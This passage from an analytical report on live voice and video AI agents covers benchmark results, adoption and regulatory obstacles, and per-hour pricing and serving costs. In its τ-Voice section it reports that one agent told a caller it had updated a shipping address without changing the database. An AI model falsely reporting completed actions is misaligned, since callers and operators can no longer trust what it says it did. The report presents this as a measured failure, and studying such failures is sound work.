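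Free voice, by contrast, is deliberately subsidized. If investors lost patience, OpenAI could abruptly cut the free allowance, even if the cost of serving it had kept falling.

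## The view that ability and acceptance set the pace

Even if OpenAI made GPT-Live free, a clinic would still face all the other obstacles to putting an agent on its phone line. If those obstacles are what hold the clinic back, cheaper computing would change little.

People who take this view make two separate claims, that live agents don't yet do the job well enough and that people and organisations are slow to adopt even good new tools. The evidence on ability is much better than the evidence on acceptance, and the evidence on ability changed a great deal during 2026.

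### Finishing a service call

The most useful test of phone agents is *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), from Sierra, a company that sells AI agents for customer service. It turns 278 tasks from an existing test of text agents into phone calls to a shop, an airline and a telecom company. A language model plays the caller, and a speech synthesiser gives it a voice. The agent has to identify the caller, follow the company's policy and make the right change to the account. The test then compares the final state of the database with the correct one, so an agent that handles the conversation well still fails if it doesn't make the required change.

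Each agent took the test with clean audio and with realistic audio. In the clean version, callers had American accents, waited their turn and phoned from a quiet room. In the realistic version, callers had varied accents, interrupted, or said "hold on" to somebody else in the room, and the audio had barking dogs and missing bits of sound. GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks by text. The voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI completed 31% to 51% with clean audio and 26% to 38% with realistic audio.

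For most of the agents, then, moving to speech caused a bigger loss than adding noise did. Two raters reviewed 91 failed calls on tasks that the voice agents should have managed, and blamed the agent rather than the simulated caller for 77. Faulty reasoning caused 29 of those failures and mishearing caused 26. Calls failed most often when the agent tried to establish who was calling. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when the caller spelled them out, and then couldn't proceed. One agent told a caller that it had updated a shipping address when it hadn't changed the database.

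Accents hurt some companies' models a lot and others hardly at all. On the retail tasks, accents alone lowered the score of xAI's agent from 48% to 30% and OpenAI's from 71% to 60%, but lowered Google's by only a point. The accents were synthetic, so the exact sizes are uncertain. Still, with differences like these, some callers would get much worse service than others from the same phone line.

Newer models score much higher. Sierra's *τ-voice*, a summary on the company's website, reports that the best realistic-audio score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026. Most of that rise, 29 points, came within about two months, when xAI released a voice model that reasons before it answers. By October, *Jarvis* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) listed GPT-Live-1, with OpenAI's large model GPT-6 Astra as its backend, at 81.7%, close to the 85% that Sierra reports for the best text models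 of the spring. The failure rate of the best voice agent fell from 62% to 18% in under a year.

The 82% score probably overstates the agent's ability slightly, because the simulated callers are more patient than real people, the company's software responds instantly, and everyone speaks English. The study also doesn't measure how often trained staff would get the same tasks right, so it can't show whether a company would gain or lose accuracy by switching.

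Scores also drop when the tasks change. *DuplexWorld* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial voice agents in 3,825 conversations covering banking, insurance, travel, healthcare, logistics and city navigation. In the business settings, the caller has already failed to solve the problem through self-service, and the agent can't transfer the call and has to work out when to look up the rules. xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 did best, completing 49% of the tasks. It had scored 67% on Sierra's test. The comparison excludes GPT-Live because it wasn't available to developers in August.

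One agent's success rate ranged from 20% to 67% depending on the subject matter, even though the test software and the kinds of audio were the same. An insurer therefore can't learn much from an agent's score in retail and would have to run its own trial. In the navigation test, the agent has a complete map but can't tell which way the pedestrian is facing, and has to turn compass bearings into instructions such as "turn around". No agent got people to the right entrance by a reasonably direct route more than 53% of the time.

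### Judging when to speak

An agent on a live call also has to speak at the right times. In Ray and colleagues' study, each company's model failed at this differently. OpenAI's quickly answered every turn but ignored only 6% of the coughs, murmurs and side remarks it should have ignored. xAI's ignored 57% of them but interrupted callers 84 times per hundred turns. Google's didn't respond to nearly a third of what callers said.

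Full-duplex models should do better here. OpenAI reports that GPT-Live-1 scores 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1 on Full-Duplex-Bench, which measures how a model handles pauses, turn-taking, interruptions and backchannels, the "mm-hmm" sounds that listeners make. The benchmark doesn't measure whether the agent solves the caller's problem, and Bhosale and colleagues found that the agents with the best conversational manners did not complete the most tasks.

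Outside tests of GPT-Live gave similar results, with one exception. Agora (2026), which sells technology for live audio, played speech to the ChatGPT app through an artificial mouth. GPT-Live ignored all 30 samples of background speech but was about half a second slower to stop when interrupted. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that human raters preferred GPT-Live-1 to the earlier voice mode 75.7% of the time.

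Agents have the most trouble when they must carry out a task during a conversation. The third version of Full-Duplex-Bench tests this with 100 recordings of real people who hesitate and correct themselves while making requests that need several tool calls. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime got 60% right, the best of six systems. The *FDB v3 demo*, the benchmark's web page, identifies a change of mind in mid-sentence as the hardest case for every model. The patient does this when she says Friday and then Thursday.

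### Agents that watch

Live video is much further behind. *InteractionBench* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who asks an assistant to say when the water boils. The assistant has to keep quiet while the pot simmers, speak when it boils and not repeat itself afterwards. The benchmark has 1,060 tasks like this, built from 812 videos, including some in which the event never happens. The score combines what the assistant says, when it says it and how well it stays silent otherwise. Volunteers who watched the videos live scored 53.6 out of 100, so the marking is strict.

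The best model, Claude Sonnet 5, scored 44.6 when software prompted it once a second to decide whether to speak. But the scoring in effect paused the video while the model processed each prompt. The commercial models, which the team reached over the internet, finished at most 6% of their checks within the second available, so nobody could have used Sonnet 5 this way in a kitchen. Smaller models that did keep up talked far too much. One system designed for live interaction spoke on about 90% of the videos in which it should have said nothing.

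The gap between models and people is wider over longer periods. In *StreamArena*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used 243 videos averaging almost an hour and a half. A viewer asks for an alert about a future event, and the system has to give the right one between half a second before the event and two seconds after it. People did this 91.5% of the time, and the earlier streaming models less than 8%. The team's own system, which splits the work between a fast front end and a slower back end, scored 55% higher than the best of these models, but still reached only about 12%.

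One reason may be that a watching assistant should almost always do nothing. Li, Guan and colleagues (*Beyond Answering*, 2026) trained a video assistant at Huawei and found that silence was the right action at about 95% of the decision points in their training data. A model trained on such data can learn to always stay silent, so they gave more weight in training to the rare moments when it should speak. These video tests are only a few months old, so it is too early to tell whether scores are rising as fast as they have for phone calls.

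### A shortage of ability or of computing?

People who think computing is the bottleneck can reasonably reply that what looks like a lack of ability is a lack of computing. A larger model that reasoned for longer would make fewer mistakes, but an operator can't run it fast enough for a live conversation, or can't afford to.

Several results support this view. The biggest single jump on Sierra's test came from adding reasoning, which takes more computation per reply. *VocalBench-zh* (2025), a test of 14 speech models in Mandarin, found that performance depended mainly on the language model inside each system. The version of VocalNet2 built on an 8-billion-parameter language model answered 56% of knowledge questions correctly, compared with 32% for the version built on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The larger version took only about a sixth longer to produce each second of speech, although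 it sounded no clearer or more fluent.

GPT-Live changes the significance of this reply because it delegates to a large backend model, which no longer has to answer within a second. The results suggest that this deadline had been holding voice agents back. GPT-Realtime-2, which uses one speech model for both talking and reasoning, scores 42.4% on Sierra's test, about half of GPT-Live-1's score with GPT-6 Astra as its backend.

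Once the deadline is gone, the remaining constraint is money. OpenAI suggests a small backend such as Luna for scheduling, but a clinic could give every caller Astra if computing were cheaper, so price explains some of the remaining gap in ability.

It is hard to say how large a part, but Wang and colleagues' results give a rough idea. Their system, Jarvis, combines an open voice model of nine billion parameters with a cheap backend, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It scores 69.2%, about two-thirds of the way from GPT-Realtime-2 to GPT-Live-1 with Astra. The systems differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but it looks as though inexpensive models can provide most of the improvement, and expensive ones add the last dozen points.

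Much of Jarvis's score comes from ordinary software. To avoid acting on a request that the caller has since changed, Jarvis keeps a numbered record of every task and its current version. A small decision model matches each new remark to a task, and code blocks any action based on an outdated version. With the same voice model and backend, replacing an existing coordination program with Jarvis raised the number of completed tasks from 29 to 192 out of 278.

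That comparison probably overstates the effect of software. The older program completed none of the tasks that required a change to the database. Several quite different systems also scored exactly 29, with 23 airline tasks and 6 retail ones, which looks like the score of an agent that never changes anything. The 29 is therefore more comparable to a zero than to the score of a weak but working agent. Jarvis reached only 38 and 33 with two other voice models, so better software seems to have let one particular voice model use ability it already had.

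Delegation doesn't help with decisions that can't wait. The voice model alone has to judge whether a pause means the patient has finished, and if it passes on the wrong surname, the backend will search for the wrong patient. Slow backends are also a problem. Uberti and Malkani's team adjusted the backend's reasoning effort and output length to get faster answers when building GPT-Live, so callers don't get everything the large model could do. OpenAI's own result on Sierra's test comes from Astra at medium effort.

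For live video, spending more money may not solve the problem. Song and colleagues found that agents that use tools became better at staying silent, but only by taking about 30 seconds for each check. An operator with plenty of chips could start a new check every second and run thirty at once, but each answer would still arrive half a minute late. A faster chip would help, as would a small model that has learned when to stay silent, and the small model may need little extra computing. Wang and colleagues used 49 recorded sessions to train a small add-on to an existing model to decide when to comment on a video game. The original model made the right decision in 30 of 96 test cases, and the model with the add-on did so in 75.

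Running GPT-Live on the same tasks with Luna and then Astra as the backend, at several levels of reasoning effort, would settle much of this for phone calls. If success rose steadily with the backend's cost, cheaper computing would bring better agents. If Luna did nearly as well as Astra, a clinic that books appointments would gain little from cheaper computing.

### Whether people want to talk to them

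Even an agent that never made a mistake would need customers willing to use it. Gartner surveyed 5,728 customers in December 2023, and 64% said they would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service. Their most common worry was that it would become harder to reach a person.

That survey is about three years old, and most of those customers had probably used only chatbots and phone menus much worse than GPT-Live. People also don't always act on what they say in surveys, especially when the alternative is a long wait on hold. The worry about not being able to reach a person will probably last longer than the dislike of clumsy machines. A company can ease that worry by letting callers ask for a human at any point, but it then saves less because it has to keep enough staff to answer them.

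Most of the evidence in the agents' favour comes from companies that sell or use them. On OpenAI's launch page, Yelp reports that its phone agent has handled calls better since switching to GPT-Live, and that callers now speak in fuller, more natural sentences. If this is accurate, some of callers' reluctance was a reaction to bad agents, and better agents will reduce it. But OpenAI chose which customers to quote, and a caller who speaks naturally may still prefer a person.

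The law also limits deployment, and lower prices wouldn't change that. In February 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the law against robocalls, so a company generally needs a person's consent before an agent phones them. The rule matters more now that GPT-Live can place calls, but it doesn't affect a clinic whose agent only answers the phone. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to ensure people know they are talking to an AI system, unless it is obvious. As voices become more natural, that exception will apply less often, so disclosure will matter more. Some callers will ask for a person as soon as they hear the disclosure.

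### Installation and the speed of institutions

Developers who use GPT-Live no longer need the code that connected the parts of a cascade, but that code was common to all voice agents. Each company still has to give the agent access to its records, write down rules that staff may know only from memory, decide which changes the agent may make alone, and test it on its own callers. Bhosale and colleagues' results differ widely between settings, which suggests that one company can't simply copy this work from another.

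OpenAI seems to regard it as an obstacle too. It now offers large companies a product called Presence, which helps them deploy agents that answer questions, take approved actions and hand over to people when necessary. Interested companies have to contact an OpenAI account director, which suggests that they can't simply switch an agent on.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the general argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate the invention of a method, the building of products on it, and the adoption of those products. They argue that each stage has its own pace, and that adoption moves only as fast as people, organisations and institutions change. Their main example is electricity in factories. For decades, owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little, and the large gains came only after they redesigned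 the factory and retrained the workers. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations and regulators want evidence first.

They also warn against measuring use by counting users. About 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but most did so rarely, and their total use came to between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. The 150 million people who talk to ChatGPT each week may each do so for only a few minutes. If so, counting session-hours would show much less use of live agents than counting users.

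Phone agents might spread much faster than electricity did if they can use existing booking software. A clinic already has a phone line, its patients know how to call, and nobody has to rebuild the premises. Faster adoption seems right for simple jobs such as taking restaurant reservations. But in a clinic or a bank, somebody has to take responsibility when the agent moves the wrong appointment or pays the wrong person. Deciding who that is involves managers, insurers and sometimes regulators, and a better model doesn't make them work faster.

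The argument is weaker for personal use of agents. A language learner who wants to practise speaking needs no approval or integration and can start the same evening. How many hours she talks depends less on institutions than on OpenAI's cap on free voice and her own interest in talking to a machine. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, business use should lag years behind scores like the 82% on Sierra's test, while personal use should respond quickly when the models improve or the limits rise.

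## What an hour of voice, camera or generated video costs

Several of the calculations so far have used $3 for an hour of live voice, which is what OpenAI charges for the voice model alone. The full price per hour also depends on how much each side talks, how long the call lasts, which backend the developer picks and whether the call comes in over a phone line. Camera input adds less than one might expect, but generated video can cost a hundred times as much as speech.

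### GPT-Live by the minute

OpenAI lists both GPT-Live-1 and GPT-Live-1.1 at $0.05 a minute. It bills by the second, including while the caller waits for the backend or mutes the microphone. Standby costs $0.02 a minute, so an hour split evenly between conversation and standby would cost $2.10. Standby works only over WebRTC, the technology that browsers and apps use for live audio, so a clinic's ordinary phone calls probably don't qualify.

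Opening a session over WebRTC normally costs 1.25 cents, the price of 15 seconds of voice time, which OpenAI credits against the conversation that follows. A tutoring app that opened a session every time a learner looked at the screen would pay the 1.25 cents even when nobody spoke.

The backend costs extra. OpenAI gives the example of a 90-second call with 7.5 cents of voice and two cents of backend work, for a total of 9.5 cents. That is a reasonable guess at what the clinic would pay to move one appointment. An hour of such calls would cost $3.80. The two cents is an illustration, though, and the real backend cost varies enormously with the choice of model.

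LiveKit, which sells software and hosting for voice agents, estimates that GPT-6 Luna costs $0.0004 per minute of conversation, or about two cents an hour, and GPT-6.1 Sol $0.0077, or 46 cents an hour. LiveKit gives no figure for GPT-6.2 Astra, but OpenAI charges four times as much for it as for Sol on every kind of token, so the same amount of work would cost about $1.85 an hour. On these estimates, an hour of GPT-Live with its backend costs between $3.02 and $4.85. These totals are rough. The backend handles only the requests that GPT-Live passes on, which would lower the cost, but it may do more reasoning on each one than LiveKit assumes, which would raise it.

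The cheapest backend doesn't always give the cheapest call. Voice time is billed while the backend works, so a model that finishes a minute sooner saves five cents, enough to buy 1,250 output tokens from Astra or 5,000 from Sol. For long jobs, OpenAI advises developers to close the voice session, let the backend carry on and open a new session when the result is ready. This works for someone who has asked an assistant to write a program, but a patient on the phone can't hang up and wait for a call back each time the appointment diary is slow to respond.

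### A ten-minute call by the token

OpenAI sells its turn-based voice models by the token. For gpt-realtime-2.1, it charges $32 per million tokens of new audio input, $0.40 per million tokens of cached audio input, and $64 per million tokens of audio output. It counts one token for every tenth of a second of the user's speech and one for every twentieth of a second of the agent's, so a minute of the user talking is 600 tokens and costs 1.9 cents, while a minute of the agent talking is 1,200 tokens and costs 7.7 cents.

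The agent's speech costs four times as much per minute as the user's, so the price of an hour depends a good deal on how much each of them speaks. For a language tutor that listened for 45 minutes and spoke for 15, the new audio would cost about $2. If the tutor spoke for 45 minutes and listened for 15, it would cost about $3.75.

A ten-minute call might consist of 20 exchanges in which the caller and the agent each speak for 15 seconds. Each exchange adds 450 tokens, 150 from the caller and 300 from the agent. Before each reply, the model rereads all the earlier exchanges, which total 0 tokens at the first exchange, 450 at the second, 900 at the third and 8,550 at the twentieth. Over the whole call, it rereads 450 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 19) = 450 × 190 = 85,500 tokens.

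| Part of the call | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Caller's speech | 3,000 | $32.00 | $0.096 |
| Agent's speech | 6,000 | $64.00 | $0.384 |
| Rereading, from the cache | 85,500 | $0.40 | $0.034 |
| Whole call | | | $0.514 |

Six such calls, an hour of talk, cost $3.09. In each call, the model rereads earlier tokens so often that the total is almost ten times the number of tokens in the call, but with caching these rereads make up only 7% of the bill. If the cache failed every time, they would be billed at the full rate and cost $2.74 per call, more than five times as much as the conversation itself.

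The number of tokens the model rereads grows with the square of the call's length, so one unbroken hour costs more than six short calls. Over the hour's 120 exchanges, the model rereads about 3.2 million tokens. Rereading them from the cache costs $1.29, which brings the total for the hour to $4.17. Without the cache, the rereading alone would cost $103. The conversation reaches 54,000 tokens by the end, which would still fit in the model's context window if its limit is the 128,000 tokens listed in OpenAI's *GPT Realtime 2*, the reference page for the preceding model.

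GPT-Live charges the same rate for every minute, however long the conversation. If the caller talks without pausing, it is cheaper than gpt-realtime-2.1 on calls longer than about six minutes, excluding the cost of GPT-Live's backend. Pauses shift the comparison in favor of gpt-realtime-2.1, because its turn-based API filters out silence before counting tokens and OpenAI doesn't charge for an open connection. A learner who spends half a lesson thinking silently pays nothing for that time.

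OpenAI doesn't guarantee a cache hit on every turn, and a developer who edits the instructions during a call loses the discount on everything after the edit. A single miss near the end of an hour would cost $1.71, more than all the cached rereading in the session.

To make sessions cheaper, OpenAI suggests capping the conversation that the model can see. Its example sets the cap at 8,000 tokens and, each time the conversation exceeds it, drops enough old messages to get back to 80% of the cap. At present rates this would make the unbroken hour more expensive, because fresh audio costs eighty times as much as cached audio. After the first nine minutes, the software would have to drop messages about every two minutes, and each time the model would have to read the remaining 6,000 or so tokens at the full rate. Rereading would then cost about $5.40 over the hour instead of $1.29. The cap is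 still useful for limiting the cost of any single cache miss to about 25 cents.

The table leaves out the cost of text. The model reads the clinic's instructions, which add about two cents to the call if they are 2,000 tokens long. It also writes some text along with its speech. In a sample usage record from OpenAI, one reply contains 91 audio tokens and 30 text tokens, and at that ratio the text adds about five cents. With both, the ten-minute call costs 58 cents, or $3.50 an hour. LiveKit puts gpt-realtime-2.1 at $0.0676 a minute, or $4.06 an hour. LiveKit may be assuming longer calls, longer instructions or more use of tools.

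Smaller and rival models cost much less. With the mini version of gpt-realtime-2.1, the sound in the same ten-minute call costs about 18 cents, or $1.05 an hour, although OpenAI warns that it is worse at following instructions and calling functions. LiveKit estimates $1.09 an hour for Google's Gemini 3.8 Live and $4.80 for xAI's Grok Voice 3.0. Prices for speech models therefore vary more than fourfold, not counting cascades.

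### The rest of the phone bill

The language model may account for little of a cascade's cost. LiveKit's calculator starts from a typical phone agent that costs $0.0479 a minute, or $2.87 an hour. The phone connection, running the agent's own program, and logging and monitoring each cost one cent a minute. Speech-to-text adds $0.0075, text-to-speech $0.0090 and the language model $0.0014.

Over an hour, that is $1.80 for the phone line and hosting, 99 cents for turning speech into text and back, and 8 cents for the language model. Most of the bill therefore pays for services that have little to do with AI chips. If the language model were free, the clinic's bill would fall by 3%. Halving the price of all three models would cut it by 54 cents, or 19%.

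This depends on using a small model. The 8 cents matches LiveKit's rate for Gemma 4 31B, a Google model that anyone can download. A clinic that chose Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google's larger models, would pay 93 cents an hour, about as much as the two speech services cost together. GPT-5.5 would cost $2.27 an hour, almost half of the total. LiveKit's text-to-speech prices run from $0.0090 to $0.0300 a minute, so the most natural-sounding voice can also add $1.26 an hour over the cheapest, fifteen times what the clinic pays for Gemma.

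On LiveKit's figures, the same phone line running GPT-Live would cost $4.80 an hour, with $3 for the voice model and $1.80 for the other services, not counting the backend. A price cut at OpenAI would matter more here, since halving the voice rate would reduce the $4.80 by 31%. With Gemini 3.8 Live, the line would cost $2.89 an hour, two cents more than the cascade. A speech model that detects the caller's tone can therefore now cost about the same as the older design, although the two may differ in how often they get the booking right.

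Some of a voice agent's costs depend on the length of the call, and others on how long each side speaks. The Next Web's *The economics of a voice agent*, by a developer who built one for business use, describes a 35-minute interview in which the participant speaks for about 20 minutes and the agent for 12. The speech-to-text service charges mostly for the 20 minutes and the text-to-speech service for the 12, while the phone company charges for all 35. At gpt-realtime-2.1's rates, the new audio in this interview would cost $1.31. GPT-Live would cost $1.75 because its billing also includes the three minutes when nobody talks.

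Badly run conversations cost more for the same result. When a caller interrupts, the operator of a cascade has often already paid for speech that nobody will hear. A slow reply makes people repeat themselves, which adds a turn and more connected time. The Next Web also describes an agent that needs 108 attempts to get 100 successful calls, which raises the cost of each success by up to 8%. If an agent failed one call in five, the increase would be about 25%, before counting staff time spent sorting out the failures.

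Cheap components can raise the bill in the same way. The developer, who worked in a language other than English, came to care more about transcription accuracy than price, because a misheard answer led to another question, another model run and a longer call.

### Adding a camera

The clearest published rates for live video are for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, an older model than Gemini 3.8 Live. Google charges $1 per million video tokens and gives this as $0.002 a minute, which implies about 2,000 tokens a minute, or anywhere from 1,500 to 2,500 because the per-minute figure is rounded. *Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Targets Real-Time Voice AI*, a news article, reports that developers send about one frame a second, which would make each frame around 33 tokens.

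That is very few tokens for a picture. The model's speech takes 25 tokens a second, calculated from Google's prices in the same way, so a frame gets about as many tokens as 1.3 seconds of speech. That may be enough to see that a pot is boiling but not to read the small print on a medicine packet.

At $0.002 a minute, an hour of camera input costs 12 cents. Google charges $0.005 a minute for audio input and $0.018 a minute for audio output, so half an hour of each costs 69 cents. Together, the hour costs about 81 cents, about a quarter of the price of GPT-Live without a camera.

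The model's input limit restricts long sessions more than cost does. After ten minutes the conversation holds about 20,000 tokens of pictures and 15,000 of sound. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Preview* gives the input limit as 131,072 tokens, which the session would reach after about 37 minutes. Sound alone would take nearly an hour and a half to reach it. An assistant watching a long repair would therefore have lost the beginning by the end, unless the developer had condensed it.

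Sending more frames, or more detailed ones, would fill the model's memory before it added much to the bill. If the agent had to follow a dance step and looked ten times a second instead of once, the pictures would cost $1.20 an hour, which a paying user would hardly notice, but the model's memory would be full in about six minutes. Using ten times as many tokens for each frame, for example to read a medicine packet, would have the same effect.

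The 81-cent figure is right only if Google bills each token once. OpenAI's turn-based models charge for the whole conversation at every reply, and Google lists caching as unsupported on Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. If Google also charged the full rate for the history at every reply, a ten-minute session with 20 exchanges would cost about 75 cents instead of 14. That would be $4.50 an hour, mostly for reprocessing earlier parts of the conversation. The billing method affects the total more than the price of a frame does, and a developer could check it on the first invoice.

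OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2.1 accepts images at $5 per million tokens, five times Google's rate for live video. If OpenAI used as few tokens per frame as Google, an hour at one frame a second would cost 60 cents, not counting any rereading. The price of camera input therefore doesn't explain why ChatGPT's Live mode still lacks it. Camera use by free users would add to OpenAI's costs, but so does every hour they spend talking.

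### Generating video

Generating video costs far more than processing it as input. Google's Gemini Omni Flash, which generates short video clips on request, uses 5,792 tokens for each second of 720p video. At $17.50 per million tokens, that is about 10 cents a second, $6.08 a minute or $365 an hour. Each second of video takes around 230 times as many tokens as a second of speech from Gemini 3.1 Flash Live.

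That price is too high for a live agent, but live video differs from clips. An agent with a face needs only a head and shoulders, usually against a still background. Google announced a product of this kind in September (Chang and Zheng, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live with Live Avatar*). McNeal (2026) reports in *Google's new Gemini Live Avatars want to make support bots feel more human* that it combines a speech model with real-time video generation, matches its lips and expressions to 97 languages, and can look things up during the conversation. Google is offering it to companies for customer service and guided walkthroughs, not to consumers. There seems to be no public per-minute price.

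The cost can still be worked out in chips. Each viewer is having a different conversation, so video at 24 frames a second needs 24 new frames per viewer every second. A chip that makes 24 frames a second serves one viewer, and a chip that makes 96 serves four. If a chip makes only 6, four have to work together to serve one viewer.

With one H100 per viewer, the picture would cost about $1.40 an hour if the operator owned the chip and up to $2.40 if it rented one. Both are less than OpenAI charges for GPT-Live's voice. With four chips per viewer, the picture would cost $5.60 to $9.60 an hour, and with four viewers per chip, 35 to 60 cents per viewer. These figures exclude the operator's profit and the cost of chips sitting idle at night, and they assume that splitting the work between chips loses no efficiency.

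Which case applies depends on the model, the picture size and the software. *vLLM-Omni Technical Report* (2026), on open software for serving speech, image and video models, explains why video is hard to serve. Most video generators start with random noise and clean it up over many passes, so the chip processes each picture several times. The software can process several users' pictures together when the jobs are compatible, as it does with text. But when frames have to reach the viewer as they are made, it has to schedule each pass separately.

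Live video also needs a memory that grows during the session, as a conversation does. In a long session, the model uses earlier frames to guide later ones, which keeps the face consistent. vLLM-Omni can keep this memory on the chip between segments of video so that the model doesn't have to rebuild it. The viewer then takes up part of a particular chip for the whole session, much as a GPT-Live caller does, even while the avatar is only nodding.

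Google's price for video clips, $365 an hour, puts a ceiling on the number of chips per viewer, but the ceiling is too high to be useful. With H100s at $2.40 an hour, $365 is enough to rent about 150 of them for each viewer. A chip could spend six seconds on each frame and still cover its rent at that price. Nothing that slow could run a live agent, so an avatar that works at all should cost far less than Google charges for clips.

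### From price to serving cost

| Service | How the hour is made up | Price per session-hour |
|---|---|---:|
| Voice, GPT-Live-1.1 | 60 minutes at $0.05 | $3.00, plus about $0.02 to $1.85 for the backend |
| Voice, gpt-realtime-2.1 | Six ten-minute calls, sound only | $3.09 |
| Voice, gpt-realtime-2.1 | One unbroken hour, sound only | $4.17 |
| Voice, cascade on LiveKit | Small language model, phone line and hosting included | $2.87 |
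| Voice and camera, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | One frame a second, each side talking half the time | $0.81, or about $4.50 if Google charges for the history at every reply |
| Generated video, Gemini Omni Flash | 720p clips, not live | $365 |

Any of these prices can change overnight while the same chips serve the same model at the same cost. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing* lists Gemini 4 Carbon at $2 per million input tokens until 30 November 2026 and $4 from the next day. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which a developer might well use as a backend, will double in price on 1 January 2027, when its introductory offer ends.

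The prices of downloadable models are better evidence of serving cost, because competition between hosts keeps them low. The language model in LiveKit's cascade, Gemma 4 31B, is downloadable, so its price of 8 cents an hour is probably not far above what it costs to run. Even OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B, a much larger downloadable model, costs under 4 cents an hour.

Computing costs are harder to infer from the prices of speech services. Transcribing an hour of speech costs 15 cents from the cheapest suppliers on LiveKit's list and $1.02 with OpenAI's GPT-Live Transcribe. The more expensive model may well be larger and more accurate. But if some firms can make money at 15 cents, simple transcription can't take much computing, and much of the price difference must come from quality, brand or profit.

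OpenAI's own price list suggests that its voice prices are well above cost too. Gpt-realtime-2.1 processes audio and text tokens with much the same computation, and OpenAI charges $0.40 per million for either when they are cached. Yet it charges eight times as much for uncached audio input as for uncached text input, and 2.7 times as much for audio output as for text output. At text rates, the ten-minute call would cost 19 cents ($1.14 an hour) instead of 51 cents. That isn't an estimate of the serving cost, because turning sound into tokens and back takes extra work and quick replies make each token more expensive to produce. But the size of the gap suggests that part of the premium reflects what customers will pay for a voice.

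A second rough estimate is close to the first. If GPT-Live earned the 70% margin that SemiAnalysis reports for inference in general, an hour would cost OpenAI about 90 cents to serve. The margin on voice may be lower, since OpenAI has been trying to win developers over to a new kind of model, so the cost could be above $1.50. It is unlikely to stay above $3, because renting a whole H100 for each caller would cost less than that.

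OpenAI charges a standby rate of $1.20 an hour for a GPT-Live session in which the model computes nothing, but an idle connection to gpt-realtime-2.1 is free. Because gpt-realtime-2.1 is turn-based, its chips can serve other people between turns. A GPT-Live session keeps its reserved capacity, and OpenAI may have to leave some of it free in case the caller starts to speak again. If the standby rate roughly follows cost, as much as 40% of the price of an hour of GPT-Live pays for keeping the model ready to talk. Cheaper tokens would do little to reduce that part, which would fall only if OpenAI could fit more waiting callers on the same chips.

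## How the need for quick replies affects the cost

Someone who types a question to a chatbot will wait a few seconds for the answer, so the operator can let the chips finish other people's work first. Callers notice much shorter pauses, so the operator of a live agent has to run the chips in ways that produce less output per rented hour. If this extra cost is large and permanent, live agents will stay expensive while text gets cheaper. Measurements of working systems suggest that the extra cost is real, but that better software removes much of it and that it falls mostly on operators with few users.

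### How quick a reply has to be

In 2009 the linguist Tanya Stivers and her colleagues timed answers to yes-or-no questions in ten languages and found an average gap of about a fifth of a second. That is too short for people to start thinking only after the question ends, so they must prepare their answers while the other person is still talking. The International Telecommunication Union's guideline for phone networks, G.114, advises a similarly short delay for sound travelling one way, normally no more than about 150 milliseconds (ms), with 400 ms as the upper limit for network planning.

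*VOXSERVE* (Kamahori, Kadekodi et al., 2026) sets 200 ms as the longest acceptable time to first audio for software that serves speech models. That limit covers only the step that turns text into sound. A complete agent also has to process the caller's words and work out an answer, and most complete agents measured so far take between a third of a second and one and a half seconds to respond.

Slow replies cost the customer money too. In a ten-minute call with twenty replies, one extra second before each reply adds twenty seconds of connected time, which costs about 1.7 cents at GPT-Live's rate. A clinic would therefore gain only a little by paying for faster answers, since the whole call costs about 50 cents.

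### Where the time goes

Two recent systems have timings detailed enough to divide the wait for a reply into parts: AURA 2.0, the video assistant that Li and colleagues built at Huawei, and Alibaba's realtime service for Qwen3.8-Omni.

| System and test | Until the first text | From text to sound | Time to first audio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.8-Omni, six seconds of speech | 591 ms | 387 ms | 978 ms |
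| Qwen3.8-Omni, six seconds of speech and video | 838 ms | 377 ms | 1,215 ms |
| AURA 2.0, one user | 157 ms | 187 ms | 344 ms |
| AURA 2.0, 16 users on two chips | 234 ms | 367 ms | 601 ms |

Alibaba's figures include the network round trip to its servers, which may explain part of the difference. According to *Qwen3.8-Omni*, the length of the request hardly affects the delay. Increasing the spoken input from six seconds to twenty delayed the first sound by only 48 ms, and adding video delayed it by about a quarter of a second. Once the reply had started, the service generated speech 6.5 times faster than it played, so the only difficult part was producing the first sound quickly.

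Both sets of timings begin when the test program signals the end of the user's turn, so they leave out the time a turn-based agent needs on a real call to detect that the user has finished. Waiting for half a second of silence, which a full-duplex model doesn't have to do, would bring Qwen3.8-Omni's total to about 1.5 seconds.

AURA 2.0 originally took 758 ms to produce its first sound. Li and colleagues cut this to 344 ms with three changes. About 86% of the reduction came from having the server keep the video frames it has already decoded and the KV cache for the earlier conversation, so each new turn needs prefill only for the newest frames and words. The system also skips speech recognition when nobody has spoken, and it passes the answer to the speech synthesiser a clause at a time, once it has at least fifteen tokens, instead of waiting for the full text.

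Most of this gain came from avoiding repeated work, which made the system faster and cheaper to run. Operators have to trade speed against cost only after they have removed that kind of waste.

### Why small batches are expensive

The obvious way to make an agent reply faster is to put fewer users on each chip. Sevilla worked out formulas for what that costs while estimating how many tokens the world's chips could produce. Sevilla's example is a rack of 72 linked Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, a downloadable Chinese model with about a trillion parameters. Each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back, and B is the number of users in the batch.

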